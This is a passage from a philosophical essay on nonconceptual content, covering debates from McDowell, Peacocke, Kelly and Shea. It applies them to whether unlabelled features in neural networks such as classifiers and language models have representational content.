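Kelly uses this condition to argue against the people who proposed it. He calls it the re-identification condition, and it requires a person who has a demonstrative concept of a thing to be able to consistently recognise that thing again as falling under the concept. She can make occasional mistakes, and the interval can be very short, but it must be long enough for her to notice a break.

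Kelly thinks the condition is right, but for his own reason. A man might always say correctly that a triangle and a square are different shapes. But if an examiner shows him the same triangle ten times and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on his left before, he might say yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks we could not credit this man with the concept he would express by pointing at the triangle and saying "that shape", because he doesn't seem to know which shape it is.

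In another version of the test, two similar greens replace the shapes. A woman always sees that they differ when they are side by side. But when she sees one of them alone, ten times in a row, she can't say consistently whether it is the one that was on her left. Because she can tell the greens apart, her experiences of them differ in content. But if having a demonstrative concept of a shade requires being able to re-identify it consistently, she has no such concept of either green, and she lacked one even while she was looking. So her experiences differ in a way that her concepts cannot capture. Conceptualists say that experience must be conceptual, so one possible perceiver like her is enough to refute them.

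Such perceivers also seem to be common. In Kelly's example, you are choosing paint for a room. You prefer one chip to another, drop them both, and can't tell which one you preferred. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, cites Diana Raffman for the well-known finding that people can discriminate perceptible properties far more finely than they can remember or identify them. This counts against McDowell only if memory is coarser than sight even over the very short intervals he allows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection, this is reasonable to suppose, since how finely we perceive a shade doesn't seem tied to how well we remember it.

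Peacocke adds that recognition is the wrong ability to look for. Nobody can recognise a shade the first time she sees it, yet her first experience of it is as specific as later ones. Even if people could remember shades as finely as they see them, someone could lose that memory and keep her sight. Tests in which she matched two samples in front of her would still show that her experience was fine-grained.

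Kelly discusses several replies and admits that he doesn't know how to answer one of them. On this reply, the woman who compares the two greens may have a single experience, whose content is that there is that difference between the samples, rather than two experiences with different contents. Similarly, one might see that two people standing together differ slightly in height without having a precise impression of how tall either is. Kelly suspects that one can't experience a particular difference between two colours without experiencing each colour, but says he has no idea how to show it.

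Other conceptualists reject the re-identification condition. Brewer proposed revising it in 2005. Chuard (2006), in *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification*, considers several versions and argues that a person can have a demonstrative concept without meeting any of them. This is somewhat plausible, because while the chip is in view, a person can think "that shade is darker than an apple's skin and lighter than a glass of Burgundy". She can therefore combine the concept with others, much as Evans's generality constraint requires. It is hard to see why forgetting the shade a minute later would mean she never had the thought.

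Peacocke, who defends nonconceptual content, agrees with the conceptualists that some demonstrative concepts last only as long as the experience. He thinks Wittgenstein's man is a poor comparison. Putting his hand on his head doesn't let the man know even which mark on the opposite wall is at roughly his own height, whereas a person who looks at a shade and thinks "that shade" knows which shade she is thinking about. If Peacocke and Chuard are right, the evidence about colour memory doesn't refute McDowell, and the dispute depends on whether a concept formed by pointing could give an experience its content in the first place.

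### Seeing before pointing

In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (2000), Heck defends Evans's view that perceptual content is nonconceptual, which McDowell rejects. Heck's objection to explaining perceptual content by demonstrative concepts is known in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as the priority argument. A person can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. If seeing it explains how she comes to have the concept, then having the concept can't be what gives the seeing its content.

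Brewer answers that this objection wrongly treats the experience as a cause of the concept. On his view, experiencing a colour sample just is entertaining a content that includes "that shade". Neither the experience nor the concept comes first, just as a figure's having three straight sides does not come before its being a triangle. This removes the circle, but it relies on a strong identity claim, which Peacocke gives two reasons to doubt.

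One reason is that people can use different concepts to point to something they see in the same way. Looking at the same figure, one person may think "that rectangle" and another "that straight-sided figure", though it may look exactly the same to both. Peacocke also doubts that someone needs the general concept of a shape, which the thought "that shape" contains, to see objects as having particular shapes. The other reason is that a demonstrative thought concerns a particular thing, while the way a shape looks is general. If I think "that shape would make a good logo", I am thinking of the shape of the object I am looking at, but another object could look exactly the same shape.

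Peacocke also argues that the content of an experience includes ways of perceiving things, and so is more than a list of the properties the experience represents. The same figure can look like a square or like a diamond, depending on which of its symmetries one sees. Middle C and the F sharp above it, played together on a piano, can sound like an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth. The listener hears the higher note as the seventh of a scale in the first case and as the fourth in the second. She needn't have any of these concepts, which music theorists use to describe how she hears the interval. Her experience involves only the way the interval sounds.

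Heck also raises an objection based on inaccurate experiences. Suppose someone hallucinates a shade that no object has ever had and that she has never experienced before. "That shade" would have nothing to refer to, but her experience would still be of a specific shade. Bengson, Grube and Korman defended conceptualism against this objection in 2011.

A complete defence of demonstrative concepts would show that people have a concept for every shade they see, which would only rebut an objection to conceptualism. To establish their view, conceptualists must also show that people could not see the shades without those concepts. The encyclopedia credits this point to Annalisa Coliva and José Luis Bermúdez.

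### Learning a new concept

Peacocke asks what happens when someone learns the concept of a pyramid by looking at one. Her experience must give her good reason to apply the concept, or she could not learn it from what she sees. But the content of her experience can't already include the concept, or she would have nothing to learn. The obvious solution is that she can see something as pyramid-shaped before she has the concept, so her experience has nonconceptual content that she draws on to learn it.

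In the doctoral dissertation *Enzo and Me*, Roskies (2004) argues that if the content of experience is entirely conceptual, we cannot explain how people learn concepts from experience, and conceptualists have to say that the concepts are innate. She considers this a serious problem for conceptualism, because it is biologically and psychologically implausible that everyone is born with all the concepts they will ever appear to learn.

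A conceptualist could reply that the learner starts with a demonstrative concept, "that shape", and builds the general concept from it. Roskies answers that the learner must acquire the demonstrative concept too. She argues that people form a new demonstrative concept by attending to something in their experience, which requires the experience to have nonconceptual content already. For example, a listener attends to a clarinet's tone and then thinks "that sound".

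She also illustrates the conceptualist view with an ordinary case, in which a novice and a wine expert taste the same 1982 Bordeaux. The expert describes cassis, strong tannins and a hint of butterscotch, while the novice says only that it is the best red wine she has ever had. The conceptualist has to say that the wine tastes different to them because they have different concepts. The nonconceptualist can say that it may taste the same to both and that only their judgments differ. Experts may well taste more than novices, but it would be strange if this were merely because they knew more words and categories.

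### Analog form and magnitudes without units

Some arguments for nonconceptual content concern the form in which perception represents things. In 1981, Fred Dretske distinguished digital from analog ways of carrying information. A representation carries the information that a thing is F in digital form if it carries no information about the thing beyond what follows from its being F. It carries the information in analog form if it also carries more specific information about the thing. The words "the kettle is hot" carry the information that the kettle is hot in digital form. A thermometer that shows 93°C carries the same information in analog form, because it also indicates how hot the kettle is. Nonconceptualists argue that perceptions carry information in analog form and beliefs carry it in digital form. Labels for network features discard information in a similar way, since the label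 "blue" leaves out how strongly the feature is activated.

Peacocke argued in 1986 that perception also represents magnitudes without units. When you see a tree, you see it as a definite distance away, but you don't see that distance in metres or feet. To state the distance in words, you have to choose a unit, and that choice adds something that was not in the experience.

Neither argument clearly refutes McDowell. He can agree that experience is more specific than most beliefs and say that the extra detail consists of demonstrative concepts, such as "that far", which specifies a distance without a unit. So both arguments depend on the objections to demonstrative concepts.

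Jacob Beck's 2012 argument avoids this weakness because it concerns how representations combine. Many animals have an approximate sense of number, duration and distance. These states become less precise as the quantities grow, so animals can easily tell two quantities apart only if the ratio between them is large enough. A pigeon might represent 10 pecks as fewer than 20, and 11 as fewer than 22, yet be unable to represent 10 as fewer than 11. It can represent each number and the relation of being fewer, but it can't combine them freely. Beck concludes that such states fail Evans's generality constraint and are therefore nonconceptual. Grant Gillett and others disputed this, and Beck replied in 2014. The limit seems to come from the way the states represent number, not from a lack of attention or memory, which counts against the possible objection that the pigeon has the concepts but a performance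 limit keeps it from using them together.

In 1988 Tim Crane gave a different argument for nonconceptual content, based on a perceptual illusion. After you watch a waterfall for a while, a nearby rock seems both to move and to stay where it is. Crane argued that this experience has a contradictory content and that conceptual contents must be consistent, so the experience is nonconceptual. Hugh Mellor disputed the argument. It is also less directly relevant to unnamed shades and features, because the observer has all the concepts needed to describe what she sees.

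### Infants and animals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke came to regard the comparison with infants and animals as the most important reason to believe in nonconceptual content. The argument is that a dog or a baby can see a brown tree in green grass much as an adult does, but lacks the concepts of tree, brown and grass. Its experience therefore has nonconceptual content, and if an adult's experience has some of the same content, then some of the adult's is nonconceptual too.

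The resemblance between animal and human perception lets the argument extend to adult humans, who do have concepts. Peacocke points out that the perceptual organs and parts of the brains of higher animals are similar to ours. He finds it hard to accept that a cat can't see a surface as being at a certain distance and angle in exactly the same sense as we can. McDowell denies that it can do so in the same sense. He accepts that animals are sensitive to features of their surroundings and have a "proto-subjectivity" that makes them more than automata, but he thinks this is only analogous to the way things look to us.

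The results of some experiments with infants are hard to explain without some kind of representation. Renée Baillargeon (1987) showed infants a few months old a screen that rotated through 180 degrees until they lost interest, then placed an object behind it. The infants regained interest when the screen seemed to pass through the space the object occupied, which suggests that they still expected the hidden object to be there.

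The experiment does not settle whether these infants have a concept of an object. Elizabeth Spelke, who studied the same abilities, described their representations in 1988 as involving an early concept of an object. In *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Bermúdez and Macpherson set a much higher standard for having a concept. They argue that it includes being able to tell justified inferences from unjustified ones, which requires being able to give justifications, and that only language users can give them. By their standard, everything a baby represents is nonconceptual. Someone who accepts the minimal test, on which discrimination is enough for having a concept, would say that nobody has shown any of it to be nonconceptual.

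### States below the level of the person

Cognitive scientists also attribute content to states of a person that are not experiences. The standard example is the zero-crossings in Marr's theory of vision, which the visual system registers even in people who have never heard of them. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition likewise credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that few speakers could state and that are framed in terms few would understand.

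These states are called nonconceptual because they are cut off from what a person believes, not simply because she is unaware of them. Learning about Marr's theory won't change her representation of a zero-crossing, for example, and she can't draw conclusions from that representation. Beliefs we are unaware of are different. You probably believed all through breakfast that the Earth goes round the Sun, without being aware of it. That belief involves the concepts of the Earth and the Sun, and it is connected to many others, so you would revise it if you became convinced that the astronomers were wrong.

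Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller claimed in 2006 that a state has nonconceptual content if and only if it is cut off from the influence of the person's concepts. There is good evidence that being cut off is not necessary, at least for experiences. Hansen and colleagues (2006) asked people to adjust the colour of a picture of a banana until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, and a banana that really was grey still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas seems to have changed how the colour looked. Macpherson argues that someone with no concept of a banana or of that yellow could still have an experience of exactly the same type, so a concept can help cause an experience without being needed to have it.

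Network features are more like zero-crossings than like experiences of red, because there is no need to suppose that the network is aware of them. But the argument from isolation doesn't easily extend to features. It applies to zero-crossings because the person has beliefs from which the visual states are isolated. A feature could be isolated in this sense only if the network had beliefs, or something similar, from which the feature was cut off. Some philosophers also reject the assumption that states below the level of the person have content. McDowell, for example, thinks they only behave as if they did.

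### Content without any concepts

In all the cases involving adults, the person lacks the concept of red27 but has many others, whereas the sceptic about the Boltz-1 latent thought that the network had no concepts. Peacocke used the name "autonomy thesis" for the claim that a creature without any concepts could have nonconceptual content, and he argued against it in *A Study of Concepts* (1992).

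According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke argued that any creature with spatial content would have at least one concept. He reasoned that to represent a place as being out there, and not merely react to a stimulus, a creature must have some grasp of its surroundings as objective. It must be able to build and update a single picture of their layout, and to recognise places where it has been before. This requires it to represent its own changing position, which Peacocke thought it could not do without at least a rudimentary concept of itself, a primitive version of "I".

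Bermúdez (1994) agreed that a creature needs to keep track of its surroundings and its own position together, but argued that it can do this from a nonconceptual point of view. A rat finding its way back to its nest must in some sense take account of where it is, and it seems able to do so without thinking "I am here". Peacocke at first resisted this argument, but in 2002 he agreed that the abilities he had described do not require a concept of the self, and he accepted the autonomy thesis.

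Bermúdez also claimed that if the autonomy thesis were false, nonconceptual content could not explain how creatures with concepts developed from creatures without them. *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* treats this claim as one of the confusions in the literature about what such an explanation requires.

Evans had taken a position between the two. As Bermúdez and Macpherson describe his example of hearing, a state of an animal's auditory system represents the direction of a sound for the animal only when it is linked to behaviour in a way that is presumably useful, as when a rat swims towards the place where it heard a sound. Responding differently to sounds from different directions isn't enough. The link to behaviour requires no concepts, but Evans thought that such a state counts as a conscious experience only if it feeds into a system that thinks, reasons and applies concepts. He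 pointed to people with blindsight, who have lost sight in part of their visual field because of brain damage but can guess correctly about objects there. Bermúdez and Macpherson think he had the explanation backwards. In their view, blindsighted people can't use the information in deliberate action because they don't experience it, and this gives no reason to think that animals without concepts have no experiences.

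After changing his mind, Peacocke still thought the difference between conceptual and nonconceptual content was important. He imagines a creature that can judge whether three objects are in a straight line only by looking, or by using a map of its surroundings that it has built up from looking. A child who has the concept of a straight line will also lay a ruler between the objects when she can't tell by eye. She accepts that there could be any number of other ways to find out, so she treats the arrangement of the objects as a fact that does not depend on how she detects it. The creature's states can be accurate or inaccurate about the same fact, but the creature has no conception of the fact as objective.

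Many unlabeled features seem more like the creature's state than the child's. A protein model responds to its input only in the way it learned in training, and it cannot decide to check its answer another way. On Peacocke's view, this would be a reason to deny that the feature is a concept, but not to deny that it has content.

### Cussins and Chrisley on neural networks

Philosophers connected nonconceptual content with neural networks almost as soon as they began discussing it. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists revived the idea of modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units. Others, whose approach became known as classical, modelled thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules, as in a computer program with a symbol for "cup" and rules for using it.

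In *The connectionist construction of concepts*, Cussins (1990) argued that the classical approach takes its theory of representation from logic. Its explanations are "conceptualist" because they consist of relations between concepts, and between concepts and the sensors and muscles that connect a creature to the world. Cussins thought such explanations do not suit connectionism properly understood. When a network's units do not correspond one-to-one with concepts, describing what the network does in terms of concepts leaves out how it works.

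Cussins needed another kind of content, and he found it in abilities. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a creature perceives possibilities for action in its surroundings. Seeing a gap in a hedge, for instance, is partly knowing how to get through it. Such content leads to success or failure and is not, strictly speaking, true or false. Concepts and the idea of an objective world develop out of these abilities, which is why he called his paper "the construction of concepts". Kelly also gives action a central role in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*. He thinks the most fruitful reading of Evans is that some perceptual content consists irreducibly in the perceiver's dispositions to act on what she perceives.

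In "Connectionism, Cognitive Maps and the Development of Objectivity" (1993), Ron Chrisley argued that cognitive science has to explain states that are not yet about an objective world, and that nonconceptual content is the right notion for describing them. A naturalistic theory of the mind needs physical vehicles for such content, and connectionist networks could supply them. His test case was a network that learns a map of its surroundings.

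Chrisley also thought that the match between networks and nonconceptual content answered some recent criticisms of networks as models of the mind. In the best-known criticism, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that nothing about a connectionist network guarantees this. If some mental states are nonconceptual, we would expect them not to combine freely, and this does not show that they represent nothing.

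Neither proposal helps much with the content of a single feature. Cussins attributed nonconceptual content to the experience of a whole creature that can act, and regarded the network as the machinery that makes its abilities possible. Boltz-1 does not move among proteins, and it is not obvious what abilities to act it would have beyond predicting structures. Chrisley's mapping network is closer to a perceiver because it has surroundings to map. A language model falls somewhere in between, more clearly when it works as an agent that can open files or run programs and respond to the results.

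### How far the conclusion reaches

The case for nonconceptual content in human perceivers is strong, although the argument from colour that made it famous is not the strongest part of it. That argument depends on the unresolved question of whether someone can have a concept of a shade that she couldn't recognise a moment later. The argument from learning avoids this question, and conceptualists can answer the argument only by claiming that a great many concepts are innate or that experiences are demonstrative thoughts. The argument from infants and animals is stronger the more one requires for having a concept.

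The arguments establish that a perceiver can represent a shade, a distance or a shape without having a concept that specifies it. They assume that perceivers represent these things at all, which neither side disputed. Peacocke notes that everyone in the debate accepts that experience has a fine-grained content and that they disagree only about what kind of content it is. They have good reason to accept this, since a person can take her experience at face value and be wrong, and she can match one sample to another or reach for the right chip. Evans asked for something similar even of a rat.

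There is no comparable agreement about features in neural networks. If the arguments for nonconceptual content succeed, a network's lack of concepts is no reason to deny that its features have contents, and anyone who doubts that the Boltz-1 latent represents something needs a different objection. But a person's ability to see red27 without a concept of it is no reason to think that the latent represents anything. Any such reason would have to come from the latent's relations to the proteins it responds to, or from its role in the network's predictions.

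## The view that a feature's content is fixed by its relations to the world

Many philosophers of mind hold that a state gets its content from its relations to the world, including what causes it, what evolution or learning selected it for, and how the rest of the system uses it. If this is also true of features in neural networks, what a feature represents does not depend on whether anyone has a word for it, though a word makes the content easier to report.

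One argument for the view is that at least some states must have content that no interpreter gave them. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that the word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think of cats. Thoughts can't get their content this way, because interpreting them would take further thoughts, and so on without end. Philosophers disagree about how states get content without an interpreter. The argument concerns minds, and someone could accept it and still insist that a network's features mean only what people read into them. But if the best account of how brain states get their content also applied to features, denying that features have content would take a further argument.

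To compare the rival accounts, suppose a network learns to judge from photographs whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. One direction in a middle layer responds to a faint texture on the lesion's surface, T, that dermatologists have no term for.

### Carrying information

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory starts from the information that a signal carries. Write r for the signal, s for the thing it comes from, and k for what the receiver already knows about s. The signal carries the information that s is F if and only if

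Pr(s is F | r, k) = 1 and Pr(s is F | k) < 1

A signal carries the information that s is F when it guarantees that s is F and the receiver's prior knowledge alone does not. This condition doesn't require anyone to have a word for F, so a feature could carry information about T before anyone had thought of T.

Now suppose that the feature fires on 1,000 of a clinic's photographs, but only 950 of these show lesions with T. The other 50 show air bubbles in the gel that the clinic spreads on the skin. So Pr(T | the feature fires) is 0.95, and by Dretske's condition the feature does not carry the information that the lesion has T. At best it carries the information that the photograph shows either T or bubbles. The condition also makes error impossible, because a signal that carries the information that a lesion has T can't occur unless the lesion has T.

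In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses the weaker notion of correlational information. One property carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the probability of the other. The feature carries correlational information about T, since its firing raises the probability of T from 0.10 to 0.95. But suppose that melanomas make up 8% of all the lesions but 60% of those that activate the feature, and that 40% of all the patients are over sixty but 65% of those whose lesions activate it are. Then the feature also carries correlational information about melanoma and age. Shea writes that all sides agree correlational information alone isn't enough for representation.

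In 1988 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state acquires this function when learning puts it in control of some behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose no training photograph showed gel bubbles, so the feature fired only at T during training. If training linked the feature to the verdict "melanoma" because it indicated T, the feature represents T, and its 50 firings at bubbles are errors.

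### How training supplies functions

Biologists use natural selection to explain why hearts have the function of pumping blood. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts. Theories that base content on functions of this sort are called teleosemantics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits Ruth Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* with the first full formulation.

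Training can play the part for a network that natural selection plays for organisms. The designers show the classifier a photograph and compare its classification with the correct one. An algorithm then slightly changes each connection in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over many repetitions, this strengthens the dispositions that reduced errors and weakens those that increased them. The classifier responds to T because doing so reduced its errors, and it reduced them because T is more common on melanomas. This explanation has the same form as the explanation of why hearts pump.

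Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that Shea's 2018 book generalises the idea. On Shea's account, an outcome can count as a success because natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to an individual organism's survival has stabilised the behaviour that produces it. Training is a form of learning from feedback.

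Evolution and learning can also supply different contents in the same creature. Shea's example is Morton and Johnson's 1991 theory of how infants recognise faces. Thirty minutes after birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. This unlearned bias gives a second system the experience it needs to learn to recognise particular people, such as John. On the theory Shea favours, the early state plausibly has the content "that's a face, look at it" because of evolution, and only learning produces a state that represents John.

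The classifier's trainers need the labels "melanoma" and "benign" to mark its verdicts right or wrong, but they don't need a word for T. The source of the labels affects what counts as success. The network succeeds by identifying melanomas if the labels come from biopsies, but by agreeing with dermatologists if they come from dermatologists' opinions. In the second case, a texture that regularly misleads dermatologists would be as useful to the network as one that indicates the disease.

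Heap and colleagues found good label scores in randomly initialised networks, and this account also explains why those scores are not evidence of content. The latents carry correlational information, but training never selected the networks' activity for anything. If the autoencoder's own training gives a latent any content, that content concerns the activations the autoencoder had to reconstruct, not the world.

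### Producers and consumers

Even if training gives the feature a function, philosophers disagree about which facts about that function determine its content. Millikan looks at the consumer, the part of the system that uses the representation. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that made it successful in the past. Here the consumer is the later layers, whose job is to give the right diagnosis. If they raise the melanoma score whenever the feature fires, the diagnosis is correct only when the lesion is a melanoma. So even if nobody can label the feature, its content would be something like "this is a melanoma", and T would only be how the network detects melanomas.

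However, the later layers may combine this feature with hundreds of others. In the example, 40% of the lesions that activate the feature are benign, and the network may still diagnose most of these correctly. The feature would then contribute to success whenever the lesion has a trait that makes melanoma more likely, which brings Millikan's answer closer to T.

Karen Neander looks at how the state comes about. On her theory, a perceptual state represents the property that the system has the function of responding to by producing that state, and the response must occur because the thing has that property. A benign lesion with T activates the feature just as well as a melanoma with T, while a melanoma without T does not activate it. It is therefore the texture that the network responds to, and the feature represents T. Neander's version suits unnamed features best, because it assigns them whatever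 property their detectors respond to, however odd it seems to us. (Philosophers disagree in a similar way over whether a frog that snaps at flies represents food or a small dark moving thing.)

Jerry Fodor proposed a causal theory that does not use functions, which Shea calls the asymmetric dependence theory. It holds that a symbol that responds to several things represents the one on which its other responses depend. If the feature did not respond to T, it wouldn't respond to bubbles either, but it could stop responding to bubbles and still respond to T. The feature therefore represents T. Shea warns that this theory is hard to apply to particular cases, because it is unclear how to assess claims about what would have happened.

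### Explaining success at a task

On Shea's own account, a correlation fixes a feature's content if it directly explains how the system achieves some outcome, rather than explaining it only through another correlation. Achieving that outcome must be a task function of the system, which means that the system does so reliably in varying circumstances and that a process such as learning has stabilised this behaviour.

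Shea applied an earlier version of this idea, infotel semantics, to NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English text into representations of its pronunciation. Before training, the patterns of activity in its hidden layer carried many kinds of correlational information but formed no relevant groups. After training, they fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, although the trainers had only corrected the network's pronunciation. Later processing used this division to find the right sounds. Shea concludes that the hidden layer represented nothing before training and represents vowels and consonants after it.

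The patients' ages do not help explain why the classifier's verdicts are right, so the feature does not represent age, even though the two are correlated. Whether it represents T or melanoma seems to depend on its place in the processing. If later layers combine it with features for other signs, such as an irregular border, then it represents T, because detecting T is a step towards the diagnosis, as detecting vowels is a step towards the pronunciation. If the feature determined the verdict by itself, its correlation with melanoma would explain the success more directly than its correlation with T, so it would seem to represent melanoma.

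The account also implies that some unlabeled units are not representations at all. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) argues that in deep networks, patterns of activation across a layer are representations, but individual nodes are not. For example, Laakso and Cottrell built a network in 2000 to classify colours. In one version, they measured the light that a colour patch reflected at 12 wavelengths and wrote each measurement, a number from 0 to 255, as eight binary digits, so the network had 96 input units, one for each digit. The unit for the third digit of a measurement is on if the number is between 32 and 63, 96 and 127, 160 and 191, or 224 and 255. A labeler who looked at the colour patches that turn this unit on would probably find nothing in common among them. The reason would be that the unit is only a fragment of a representation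 of a number, not that the labeler lacked a concept.

Shea holds that a second kind of relation, structural correspondence, can also fix content. Two structures correspond if their parts can be matched in a way that preserves a pattern of relations. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The relations among the cells therefore correspond to the relations among the places, and according to several models the rat's brain uses the relations among the cells to find short routes.

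The lesion classifier might likewise arrange textures so that similar ones produce nearby patterns of activation. A pattern halfway between the patterns for two familiar textures could then represent an intermediate texture, even if no one had a name for it. But almost any structure corresponds to very many others, so this correspondence would bear on what the patterns represent only if later layers responded to the distances between them and the network's success depended on how well those distances matched the similarities between the textures.

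### Cappelen and Dever on alien content

All these theories began as accounts of human or animal minds. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) ask whether they need changing for artificial systems. They describe Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank rejects her. She asks what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank explains that the network learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films. For Cappelen and Dever, this causal history is part of what gives the output its meaning. Lucie also asks what 13,483, the output of a neuron in the middle of the network, means. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself, and that the bank can learn something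 only from the network as a whole. On the theories above, the bank would need to find out what the neuron's activity contributes before it could say that.

In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever adapted theories of human meaning by removing the parts that apply only to humans. Their *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) considers a more radical possibility, that artificial systems have contents we lack and that these contents come about in ways unlike ours. A metasemantics is an account of which facts make something mean what it does.

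In their main example of alien content, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and other data. It identifies a crucial factor and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent period of high atmospheric pressure as carriers of it. The factor might be a known disease, or a new one that would only need a name. Or it might fit none of our categories, such as disease or violence, so that we would struggle even to work out what sort of thing it was. The texture T is much closer to the new disease than to the last case, because everyone knows what sort of thing a texture is.

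An opponent could argue that alien content is impossible because a good enough interpreter could always translate it. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson described how someone might interpret an unknown language by working out what its speakers believe and want. Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might recognise that a creature is sorting things into categories and still find that none of our categories match. An AI system might also have no beliefs or desires, in which case the method couldn't be used. The first reply assumes that interpreters couldn't learn the new category, but Cappelen and Dever themselves discuss ways people might acquire such a content or find a substitute for it.

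The case for a different metasemantics is more direct. Some theories say that an utterance's meaning depends on the speaker's communicative intentions, and others that it depends on what best connects the speaker's perceptions with her actions. Neither kind of theory can apply unchanged to an AI system that has no intentions, perceptions or actions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the right account for such systems would likely be different from ours. They argue only that alien content is possible, not that it is likely. An alien metasemantics might even produce entirely familiar contents.

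Cappelen and Dever also recognise that this makes it too easy to find content anywhere. In one example, Alex says that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. Alex needs to explain why the crystals could make the rock mean anything. Cappelen and Dever compare this to asking what would count as a recession in a society without banks or money. A slump in barter might count, because a recession is a kind of slowdown in economic activity, but everyone needing a haircut would not. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever fixes it must explain why it has those truth conditions and not others.

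Selection by training can explain why the feature that responds to T is accurate when it fires at T and inaccurate when it fires at bubbles. Nothing comparable distinguishes accurate arrangements of quartz crystals from inaccurate ones. Where even the notion of truth conditions doesn't apply to an AI system, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what purposes contents serve, such as explaining and assessing what a system does, and looking for facts about the system that could play a similar role.

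### Eklund's kinds of alienness

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund argues that these examples conflate several kinds of alienness. The mildest is a language with strange predicates, like Goodman's "grue". We might be unable in practice to learn such predicates, but they are still predicates, so Eklund does not count the language as alien. He thinks such languages are plainly possible and guesses that some human languages may contain words that would seem grue-like to us. On this classification, T is not alien, and even the factor in the data-mining case would be alien only in Cappelen and Dever's sense.

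Eklund calls a language alien only if its structure differs from ours. It might build its sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates nor anything else familiar, or it might describe the world without having sentences that are true or false. Examples are easy to invent but hard to assess. A language that allows the sentence "Socrates Plato" looks alien, but if the sentence means that Socrates is Plato, it expresses a familiar thought. Conversely, a system that produces ordinary English sentences might use them to express something different from what we would mean. So for each example we have to ask whether it represents anything and whether what it represents is alien. Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't.

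Deep learning systems learn language with general-purpose methods, while linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that humans rely on innate structures specific to language. If those linguists are right, Eklund speculates, a language that an AI system developed for itself might not share the structure of human languages. His speculation concerns whole languages, not single features, but it suggests that if a network's features combine in ways unlike our words, we could find a word for each feature and still not understand what the network represents.

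Eklund also disputes the need for an alien metasemantics. He thinks that a general theory of how things get their meaning should cover every possible case, with human language and AI systems as special cases. He adds that Davidson's Swampman already shows that theories based on evolution are too narrow. Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human that forms by chance and so has no evolutionary history. Theories that require such a history imply that he has no contentful thoughts, which seems wrong to many people.

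The same problem arises for the lesion classifier. If a random number generator happened to produce the trained network's parameters, the resulting network would diagnose lesions just as well, but its feature for T would have no training history. A defender of functional theories could say that the feature would acquire a function once doctors kept using the network because its diagnoses were right. This fits Shea's list of stabilising processes, but it implies that the feature represents nothing at first and T later, although nothing inside the network has changed.

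### Networks that receive only text

Lesions affect the photographs that the classifier receives, but many language models receive only text, so some people doubt that their features could be about anything else.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition would lead only to more meaningless shapes. He concluded that the symbols in a classical computer program have no meaning of their own, because only the people who interpret them connect them to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the same difficulty arises for language models, which process lists of numbers rather than symbols.

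Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a model trained only on text has access to the forms of language and the relations among them, but not to what they mean. They compare it to an extremely intelligent octopus that listens in on two English speakers who communicate by underwater cable from separate islands. Once the octopus can predict how each speaker will respond, it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It may reply convincingly to messages about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way of connecting the signal to one.

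In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if training or evolution selected it for doing so. They restate the argument in a later Brains Blog post with the same title. People write about coconuts because they have dealt with them, so text carries indirect information about coconuts. We also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books and instruments, but unlike us, a language model depends entirely on indirect sources.

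To meet the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Fine-tuning rewards accurate answers, among other things, and accuracy depends on the world. Internal states that help produce accurate answers therefore persist because of the information they carry about the world. More tentatively, they think that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces because this helps it predict the next move. Researchers have found such states in game-playing models and shown that they affect the output. Adding a camera or a robotic body wouldn't automatically help, because training would still have to select the states for carrying the right information.

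Williams doubts that the indirect link is easy to establish, because people often write about absent, imaginary or false things, so a word's occurrence is a poor sign that the thing is present. He considers structural correspondence instead. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models' internal states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours, with similar colours closer together. Gurnee and Tegmark found similar correspondences with places on a map and dates in history. But these arrangements may reflect only which words tend to occur together. If patterns in text mirror relations among colours, a model that tracks the text will mirror them too.

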